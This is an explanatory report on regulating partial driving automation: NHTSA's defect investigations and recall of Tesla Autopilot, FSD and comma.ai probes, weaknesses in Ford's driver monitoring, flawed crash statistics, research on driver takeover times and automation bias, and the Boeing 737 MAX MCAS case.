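A car that does not enforce its own design conditions depends on the driver to stay within them and pay attention. Carmakers encourage this with warnings and driver monitoring. In the United States, NHTSA has set no rules on where a Level 2 system may run or how closely it must monitor the driver. Instead, it investigates crashes and can order a recall if they reveal a safety defect.

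### Acting on defects instead of setting rules in advance

NHTSA (2016) explained this approach in guidance published a few months after the Williston crash. The agency traditionally writes a safety standard only after companies have developed and proven a technology. Its power over defects does not depend on a standard, so it can act against a dangerous new system immediately. The guidance is not binding, but it draws on binding court decisions.

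There is a good case for waiting to write a standard. In 2016 nobody had much evidence of how owners would use partial automation. A standard written then might well have required a sensor that detects hands on the steering wheel, a common method that later proved weak. Without a standard, carmakers could try cameras, shared steering and geofences, and the regulator could compare the results. Defect law also covers dangers that rule-writers did not foresee.

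Waiting can also avoid restricting a feature whose failures turn out to be minor. Tesla owners can use a phone app to move their cars short distances in car parks, and NHTSA investigated the feature in nearly 2.6 million cars. It found about 100 crashes, most of which caused slight damage and none of which caused injuries. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 after Tesla updated the software, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

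Foreseeable misuse by customers does not excuse a carmaker under defect law. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures from reasonably foreseeable "owner abuse". The court said the law also protects "lackadaisical" owners. The number of failures need only be more than trivial, and whether it is significant depends on factors such as the severity of the harm and the failure rate of comparable products. If the agency knows the engineering cause of a hazard, it does not have to wait for any failures.

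NHTSA applied this reasoning to automation, saying that a system that lets drivers give up control may pose an unreasonable risk if it "fails to adequately account for" inattentive drivers who have to take control back. The NTSB's position is similar, but it wants limits from the start, while NHTSA has to show that a particular design is unsafe and in practice has relied on crashes to do so.

European regulators can object before a system goes on sale. In 2026 a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against the Europe-wide release of Tesla's supervised self-driving software unless Tesla disabled the software's ability to exceed speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026).

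### Two investigations of Autopilot, with opposite results

After the Williston crash, NHTSA investigated 43,781 Teslas and closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. Most of the other crashes NHTSA reviewed had developed in less than three seconds, so the agency considered such a long distraction uncommon, though foreseeable.

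NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain what misuse it had anticipated. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or use Autopilot in unsuitable conditions. The agency concluded that Tesla's safeguards appeared to address the risk. These included alerts to hold the wheel and a then-new "strikeout" penalty for drivers who ignored them. NHTSA also wrote that designers should consider restricting systems on unsuitable roads, but it did not treat the lack of a restriction as a defect.

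In 2021 NHTSA began a second investigation, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. This one focused more on how Autopilot performed in practice than on how it was meant to work. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. The other 467 fell into three groups.

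| Type of crash | Crashes | Typical circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | An attentive driver had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe |
| Loss of grip | 145 | Autopilot was steering on a wet or slippery road, against Tesla's advice |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's hand on the wheel switched off the steering but not the cruise control |

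Thirteen of the frontal collisions were fatal, killing 14 people. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been in view in 109 of the frontal collisions. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight. Across 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

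In one fatal crash, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. The crash was much like the one at Williston seven years earlier, and it happened on the kind of road for which Tesla said Autopilot was not intended.

These figures cover only crashes and leave out drivers who looked up in time, so they cannot be used to estimate how often Autopilot's users were inattentive. The monitoring did let seriously inattentive drivers continue, since the drivers who crashed had met Tesla's criteria for engagement.

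NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with few restrictions on use. The rivals it tested let drivers adjust the steering by hand and then resumed lane centring. Autopilot resisted the driver's hand and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving and leave them unaware that the car had stopped steering. In 43 of the 55 accidental overrides that the agency studied in detail, the crash came less than five seconds after the override.

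When NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do, and that this gap "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes" (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). In 2017 it had accepted a similar set of safeguards. The main difference in 2024 was that it had more crashes to examine, including at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse seemed to have played a part. The biggest drawback of waiting for proof of a defect is that such crashes continue in the meantime.

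### What the 2023 recall changed

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, almost every Tesla on American roads. The company disagreed with NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring but agreed to add warnings and alerts (Electrek, 2024). The remedy was a software update that required no garage visit, and few recalls that require a repair reach so many vehicles so quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 90 per cent of the cars had received the update by the end of March 2024, and 98.8 per cent by the end of 2025.

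The update had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that the steering had switched off | An optional setting that also ends cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers used Autopilot off the motorway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls, such as stop signs |
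| Drivers disengaged as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers disengaged later | A one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether a cabin camera was available |
| Drivers could miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

After the recall, drivers could still use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it. Autopilot required more attention from the driver near a junction but still operated, so the recall did not provide the built-in limit that the NTSB had recommended in 2017.

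The suspension was a stronger measure because it responds to a driver's record as well as to a single lapse. McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, had 23 strikeouts in three months and would have reached either threshold several times.

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another to check whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, including all three types from the earlier investigation. None had reported injuries. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference between the old and updated software in when warnings began. The optional setting for accidental overrides was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the new checks that follow activation.

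The 20 crashes between the recall and late April 2024 amount to fewer than five a month. In roughly a year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes therefore do not prove that the recall failed, but the later count was preliminary, some reports arrive late, and many cars did not have the update for the whole period. Tesla had also issued a separate update to reduce skids on wet roads, so the recall might not account for any fall in skidding crashes.

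A fair comparison must account for distance driven. In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for its weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the remedy, and for the number of warnings cars had displayed. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion, so although nearly every car received the update, the public does not know how much it changed drivers' behaviour.

### Full Self-Driving and an add-on device

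Tesla also sells a more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can obey traffic signals and change lanes. Two NHTSA investigations of FSD concern dangers that restricting it to certain types of road would not prevent.

One investigation, into crashes in poor visibility, began in October 2024 and covered four crashes and 2.4 million cars. By March 2026 the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters reported that it was extending the case to 3.2 million cars. It also upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. The agency is concerned that FSD failed to detect common conditions such as glare and dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before a crash.

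NHTSA (2026) is now assessing whether the system can detect that its view has deteriorated and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". A warning in the last second would be of little use to the driver, though it might satisfy a rule that required only a warning. Tesla has updated how FSD detects poor visibility, but the change might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

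The other investigation, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists running red lights among the violations cars committed with the system on. In December, NHTSA asked Tesla for information on how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). If FSD runs a red light, a driver who trusted it may have supervised it badly, but the system made the original error.

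Sleeping drivers are a clearer case of misuse. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transportation secretary for action after NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Krishnamoorthi also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed, or with drivers using hats or sunglasses to interfere with it. The agency's tests of the recall had already suggested that the camera was a weak point.

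In the same month, NHTSA opened an inquiry into comma.ai, whose add-on device gives an existing car automatic steering and speed control. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths*, the device works with more than 325 models from 27 brands and has over 30,000 users in the United States. The agency knew of five crashes that happened with the device powered on or engaged and injured 14 people. Three people died in two of the crashes. The inquiry will examine whether the system detected other vehicles adequately and whether its safeguards worked.

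An add-on device makes it harder to decide which company has the developer's duty. The carmaker may have restricted its own system to certain roads, but those limits do not necessarily apply to another company's software. Under NHTSA's 2016 guidance, aftermarket devices and their software count as motor vehicle equipment, so their makers answer to the regulator and have the same duty to report defects as carmakers. Enforcement could still be difficult because the add-on's maker has released its code, and a skilled user could build a version with weaker safeguards.

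### What drivers do when the system is on

Studies of everyday driving can show behaviour that never leads to a crash. In research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 volunteers each drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. Over roughly 12,000 miles on Autopilot, they triggered nearly 3,900 warnings, with a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

The warnings worked in that drivers usually responded within seconds, and fewer warnings escalated as the weeks passed. But a driver who has learned to nudge the wheel on cue can then go back to a phone, and the Institute concluded that drivers had adapted in ways that let them do other things. Fourteen volunteers driving one model are too few to establish an average for all owners, but their behavior shows that a prompt response to a warning is poor evidence of attention.

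The NTSB cites several other studies of real driving. Two by Ian Reagan and colleagues, from 2021 and 2025, found that drivers handled phones and in-car screens more often with partial automation than when driving manually. Others found that drivers' average and longest glances away from the road were both longer with partial automation.

Drivers may switch the system on when the road is quiet, and they might use their phones more on quiet roads even without the system. Studies that compare similar roads and traffic reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because the driver still decides when to use the system. Even so, the results fit decades of research on people who monitor automation in other industries.

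In an Insurance Institute survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, first reported in 2022, 53 per cent of those with Cadillac's Super Cruise were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has a geofence and a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, so good safeguards evidently do not prevent overconfidence. Hands-free driving may even encourage it. But owners who said they were comfortable did not necessarily drive that way, and they may have understood "self-driving" in different ways.

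Expert opinion is even weaker evidence. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists, 30 per cent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading safety problem, according to Claims Journal. The brake maker Brembo paid for the survey, which did not measure how drivers behave.

### What the cameras missed in the BlueCruise crashes

Ford's system follows the driver's eyes with a camera, which should be harder to satisfy than a sensor in the steering wheel. The system alerts the driver after five seconds of looking away from the road, but a look back of only 0.2 seconds restarts the count. If the driver ignores the first alert, the system adds sounds and vibration, and finally slows the car to about 6 mph or stops it.

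The NTSB recovered the sequence of glances from the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The system rated the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Its rules would let a driver look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road only 4 per cent of the time.

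A limit on single glances would not have caught the driver either. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend keeping each glance away from the road to two seconds or less, and each of his last three glances was shorter than two seconds.

He had, however, received two alerts for longer looks away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The Philadelphia driver received one alert, 26 seconds before her crash. These alerts may have made the drivers look up, but they did not restore lasting attention, which is a serious problem for any safeguard that relies on repeated reminders.

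Euro NCAP sets stricter requirements for cars that want its top ratings.

| Behaviour | Ford's system | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added together | Detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Could count as looking at the road | Detected as phone use |

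These thresholds might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. They would probably have produced the two alerts about two seconds earlier. None of the last three looks away reached three seconds, so only the running total could have triggered another alert. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems slightly too high, because the look that set off the first alert was mostly over before those 30 seconds began. The total could still have reached the ten-second threshold before the crash, but only if he never looked at the road for two full seconds in between. Ford's data do not show whether he did.

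The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it cannot see what lies between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It could therefore mistake the Philadelphia driver's looking at her phone for looking at the road. In the NTSB's tests, it correctly identified when a driver looked at the top of the dashboard, just below the glass, but not when a driver looked at a phone. The one image it saved before the crash showed part of a rectangular object in the driver's hand, with her thumb around it. Software designed to detect phones as well as eye movements might have recognised it.

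Ford did not design its driver-monitoring camera to detect drowsiness or alcohol impairment, and no camera can reliably detect whether a driver looking at the road is paying attention to it. Better monitoring can therefore reduce visible distraction more than it can reduce complacency. The NTSB still considered Ford's combination of a camera and a steering wheel sensor an improvement on a wheel sensor alone.

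The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no standard for driver monitoring. In 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require systems that count repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and alert drivers early enough to minimize the time their eyes are off the road. NHTSA has told the board that it has the expertise to write a standard and is continuing its research.

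### Whether partial automation lowers crash rates

Some misuse might be acceptable if the systems prevented more crashes than they caused. In its 2017 investigation, NHTSA calculated that Teslas crashed almost 40 per cent less often after receiving Autopilot's steering function, which is the best-known figure in the systems' favour.

The calculation used airbag deployments per mile and included all driving after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. Only about a third of the cars had been driven before installation. The consultancy Quality Control Systems later obtained the data and reported in 2019 that the mileage was incomplete for most of the cars. Among those with complete records, the crash rate had risen after installation. Neither result is a reliable estimate of Autopilot's effect.

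Tesla's later figures usually give the distance driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device deployed. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record. A company that compared its own airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes nationally would therefore make its cars look more than five times safer, even if they crashed as often as other cars.

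Road type can distort a comparison even when both sides count crashes in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million miles on other roads, and that automation changes neither rate.

| Driving | Share on motorways | Share on other roads | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automation | 90% | 10% | 1.2 |
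| Without automation | 30% | 70% | 2.4 |

Automation appears to halve the crash rate only because people use it mostly on safer roads. The age of the car, the age of the driver and the weather can skew the comparison in similar ways. New cars also tend to have automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes even without automatic steering.

In June 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that relied on a Reuters investigation and said Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. The letter warned that such claims may affect how drivers use the system, so flawed statistics could encourage misuse.

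The Insurance Institute's finding that partial automation did not lower crash rates is better evidence than a company's own totals, but it does not rule out a small benefit, a small harm, or large differences between systems. Researchers have not yet established whether partial automation prevents more deaths than it causes.

Official crash reports cannot settle whether these measures reduce misuse, partly because manufacturers do not learn of every crash. Ford heard about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum. Its cars did not transmit a signal when an airbag deployed, and it submitted only 35 reports of crashes involving partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025. Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, so its higher count partly reflects better detection, though NHTSA judged that this did not fully explain the difference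 between Tesla and its rivals. Tesla still misses crashes when a car has no signal or the impact damages its antenna. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA also suspects Tesla of under-reporting crashes in poor visibility.

The public has even less information than the regulator. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified the crashes from partly redacted federal records.

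Crash counts also depend on how recently Autopilot must have been on for a crash to be included. NHTSA used a limit of 15 seconds in 2017 and 30 seconds when it checked the recall. At Key Largo, Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, so a count limited to crashes with the system still running at impact would have missed it. But a longer period also includes some crashes that happened after a driver had safely taken over.

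Even a complete crash count is hard to interpret without the distance driven. Suppose that the three deaths linked to comma.ai's device all happened in one year. If its 30,000 American users each drove 10,000 miles with it that year, they covered 300 million miles. At the national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths would be 3.6. If they each drove 2,000 miles with it, the expected number would be about 0.7. Three deaths could therefore be slightly fewer than expected or about four times as many.

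Forty-three videos establish that people can apparently fall asleep in a moving Tesla without the car stopping promptly, which is enough to make the misuse foreseeable. But videos, too, cannot show what share of drivers do this or whether the number is rising, because people choose what to film and post.

NHTSA can act without these crash rates, but it needs them to tell whether a remedy has worked. Defect law requires only a significant number of failures, and in the Autopilot case NHTSA relied on the circumstances of individual crashes. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require cars to notify their manufacturers of serious crashes and to record when partial automation was on. In 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider new recording requirements of this kind. Such rules would give a better count of crashes, but to calculate rates, regulators would also need the miles driven with each system on each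 type of road.

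## Whether a supervisor can intervene in the time available

In more than half of the frontal Autopilot collisions that NHTSA could time, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. Whether five seconds is enough depends on the car's speed and on how quickly a supervising driver can take over. Experiments can measure that reaction better than crash records can, because researchers control when the hazard appears.

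### The steps of an intervention

The time available must be long enough for a supervisor to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and for the action to take effect.

| Step | Driver approaching a stopped car | Officer supervising a ship's gun |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees the stopped car | Sees a new object on the display |
| Understand | Realises that the system will not brake | Realises that the gun is treating a friendly jet as a missile |
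| Decide | Chooses to brake or steer | Chooses to stop the gun |
| Act | Moves a foot to the brake | Presses the stop control |
| Take effect | The car slows | The gun stops, but shells already in the air fly on |

Understanding a situation is harder for a supervisor than for someone driving an ordinary car. When the car ahead stops, both have to realise that it has stopped, but the supervisor also has to work out whether the machine has detected it. The easiest way to find out is to wait, which uses up the time left to act.

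### One time budget

The Ford in the San Antonio crash was travelling at 74.7 mph, or 33.4 metres per second. Suppose a driver at that speed starts braking 1.5 seconds after a stopped car comes into view, and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is firm braking on a dry road.

1. Before braking starts, the car covers 33.4 × 1.5 = 50 metres.
2. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration: 33.4² ÷ (2 × 7) = 80 metres.
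3. The total is 130 metres, which the car would cover in 3.9 seconds at its original speed.

The driver must therefore see the stopped car at least 3.9 seconds before they would hit it. The table shows the effect of changing the speed and reaction time. The middle reaction time, 2.7 seconds, is close to the average in studies of drivers taking over from automation.

| Speed | 1.5-second reaction | 2.7-second reaction | 5-second reaction |
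|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 59 m (2.9 s) | 83 m (4.1 s) | 130 m (6.4 s) |
| 74.7 mph | 130 m (3.9 s) | 170 m (5.1 s) | 247 m (7.4 s) |
| 80 mph | 145 m (4.1 s) | 188 m (5.3 s) | 270 m (7.6 s) |

A driver at 45 mph who takes five seconds to react needs the same distance to stop as a driver at 74.7 mph who takes 1.5 seconds. Small delays also matter a great deal at high speed. If the driver at 74.7 mph is 130 metres from an obstacle but takes 2.7 seconds to start braking, the car hits it at about 53 mph. On a wet road, where the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, a driver at 74.7 mph who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs the obstacle to be at least 5.7 seconds ahead at the car's initial speed.

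Steering around an obstacle can take less distance than stopping, but it needs clear space to steer into. It can also lead to a different collision, as it did for the driver in Philadelphia who avoided the stationary car and then hit the barriers.

### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

A supervisor who is looking at a hazard can still fail to intervene in time. In two of the three test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 drivers supervised a Volvo for half an hour as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The car in front then swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

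The researchers had told the drivers to supervise throughout and had explained the system's limits, including objects in the lane. At least 12 of those who crashed had received classroom training. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road. Nearly all of the 30 drivers required to hold the wheel did so, but holding it made little difference. Nine of the 30 crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

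Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video of the same 76 drivers to time their responses. The object was briefly visible from a crest 11 seconds away, and the typical driver showed surprise more than seven seconds before reaching it. Drivers with high and low trust in the car noticed the object at about the same time, but the typical high-trust driver began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group. None of them braked, and about a third never touched the wheel.

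With a 1.5-second reaction and firm braking, a car at 70 km/h needs about 56 metres to stop, and these drivers had about 60. That was just enough for a driver who understood at once that the car would do nothing. Nearly all the drivers who crashed said they had expected it to act. They may partly have been explaining away the crash, since the researchers asked about trust only afterwards. Drivers may also have been less afraid of an inflatable car than of a real one, though knowing that researchers were watching probably made them more careful.

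The 2018 study, written entirely by Volvo Cars employees, concluded that designers should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. The NTSB's view is similar.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a newer simulator study, found that drivers responded later when supervising an automated system, even after being told it could not respond to any hazard. The 48 drivers travelled through a town at 30 mph, sometimes driving by hand and sometimes supervising with their hands off the wheel. When a pedestrian stepped out or a car turned across the road, they looked at the hazard about equally early in both modes, but they braked or steered 0.6 to 1.05 seconds later when supervising. At 30 mph, a car travels about 8 to 14 metres in that time.

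Misplaced trust is a less obvious explanation for the delay here than in the Volvo experiments. Drivers who are already steering and working the pedals can slow down as a precaution, while a supervisor has to interrupt the system to do the same. The drivers met a hazard or possible hazard about once a minute, so they had good reason to stay alert. The delay could well be longer on a real journey where nothing has happened for an hour.

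### How long drivers take to take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of the variation reflects how much time drivers had to respond. Those with more time usually took longer, because they could check their mirrors or adjust their position first.

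Some of the differences between conditions are large compared with a budget of four or five seconds:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| An alert, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| An audible alert, compared with a visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

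The results for closed eyes and audible alerts come from five or fewer studies each. The average of 2.72 seconds is probably too low. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and most involved repeated takeovers, which make people faster. The average also excludes drivers who never responded.

A design that works for the average driver can still fail many others. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second, and are skewed by a few slow drivers, as reaction times usually are. If the distribution is log-normal, about 3 per cent of takeovers would take more than five seconds, or nearly 30,000 in a million urgent takeovers.

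A good takeover depends on control as well as speed. A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, found that faster takeovers were associated with harsher braking and steering and moderately more crashes. Emergencies make people both quicker and rougher, so this does not mean that reacting slowly is safer. But a developer that reports only how fast drivers touched the controls has not shown that they regained control safely. The earlier review by Zhang and colleagues associated urgency with faster takeovers, while the later review associated urgent requests with slower ones.

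### Following a machine's advice under time pressure

Other supervisors decide whether to accept a machine's recommendation rather than taking over the controls. Recent experiments suggest that these supervisors rely more on the machine when they are short of time, but not that they always accept more of its mistakes.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 American online volunteers whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. The researchers told the volunteers, truthfully, that a simulated face recognition system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. The volunteers gave an initial answer, saw the system's answer, and then gave a final one.

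The system's advice raised the volunteers' average accuracy from 65 to 79 per cent. They changed their answers on 17.7 per cent of pairs when they had two seconds to look, and on 14.8 per cent when they had ten. Volunteers who had been right often changed their answers when the system was wrong, but the researchers found no significant increase in this when viewing time was shorter. Each volunteer saw only two system errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed such an increase.

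The comparison with the system alone is less favorable to human oversight. The system would have made about 8 mistakes in 100 pairs, while the volunteers made 21 with its help, because they rejected its correct answers more often than they corrected its mistakes. They were not trained examiners, and they could no longer see the photographs when they gave their final answers. People are unlikely to improve on a system's advice when they have nothing to check it against.

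Professional experience seems to help. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. They judged half the images under time pressure. The AI made them more accurate on average, but in about 7 per cent of cases bad advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

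More time to decide does not always make people less reliant on an AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI in emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people given longer to decide were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake thought longer but tended to follow wrong advice more often. Extra seconds improve supervision only if the supervisor has independent evidence to check, such as a camera image or a second sensor.

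### Decisions to use force

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested automation bias with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, after which they could change it and had to choose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong.

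In the first experiment, with 135 people from a university sample, participants changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67 per cent of cases. Participants' original answers in the first experiment were right 72 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. The robot's random advice lowered accuracy because most of the original answers were correct, so changing them usually made them wrong.

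The images were brief, but participants could take as long as they liked to decide, so the experiment shows deference under uncertainty, not under a deadline. The participants were ordinary people doing a memory test, without an operator's training, rules of engagement or other sources of information. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the task seriously, but the figures of 58 and 67 per cent are not reliable estimates of how often a drone crew would defer.

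Evidence from military participants is more relevant to real operators, but still indirect. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months. The cadets then decided how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 48 per cent changed their answer, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. Most of those who had changed did so again after the opposite advice. This shows that advisers can sway cadets, but not that cadets defer more to machines than to people. The decision had no correct answer, so changing it was not necessarily a mistake.

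Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could revise their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. The study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not follow anyone through a course. If training has the same effect, a short introductory course could make some operators more prone to automation bias.

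*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, which is a good reason not to apply results from online volunteers directly to armed forces. The study also warns that risk can come from senior commanders as well as individual operators, because commanders could adopt a flawed system or build their procedures around it. Even an operator with excellent judgement can do little to intervene if the procedure allows three seconds for each target.

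None of these four studies tested experienced weapon operators who had only seconds to decide. They show that people can defer to bad machine advice even when lives appear to be at stake, but they don't show how often trained crews do so in combat.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots are highly trained supervisors, but Boeing overestimated how quickly they would understand a failure. The 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

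Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Its safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and correct it promptly, if necessary by switching off the motor that moved the tail. According to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing assumed they would respond within about four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

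Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore had only one problem to deal with. On the flights that crashed, the faulty sensor reading that triggered MCAS also shook the control column to warn of a stall and made the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews could hardly have missed that something was wrong, but they had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

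The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor, with help from an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and landed safely. Switching it off took them minutes rather than four seconds.

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB wanted Boeing to reassess its assumptions about how pilots respond, accounting for every alert a failure could set off, and wanted the same check for other airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods of testing such assumptions, and standards for tools that help crews identify the underlying fault.

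The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 after Boeing redesigned MCAS. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each high-nose event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. The FAA also required simulator training. These changes give pilots more time and make a slow response less dangerous, so safety depends much less on their reacting within four seconds.

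Rules for other aircraft have changed more slowly. A December 2020 law required newly certified airliners to have alerts that distinguish urgent warnings from lesser ones and help crews prioritise. Two later versions of the 737 MAX were going to miss the law's deadline, and in 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements. In 2024 the FAA tightened its general rule on safety assessments, mainly to deal with combinations of failures, including hidden ones.

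### What training and design can change

Practice seems to work better than explanation. Drivers in the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed were about a second faster at their second takeover, while many drivers in the Volvo experiments still waited for the car to act after classroom training. At 74.7 mph, a car travels 33 metres in a second. But part of the gain may come from drivers expecting another test, and the gain could fade after months in which nothing goes wrong.

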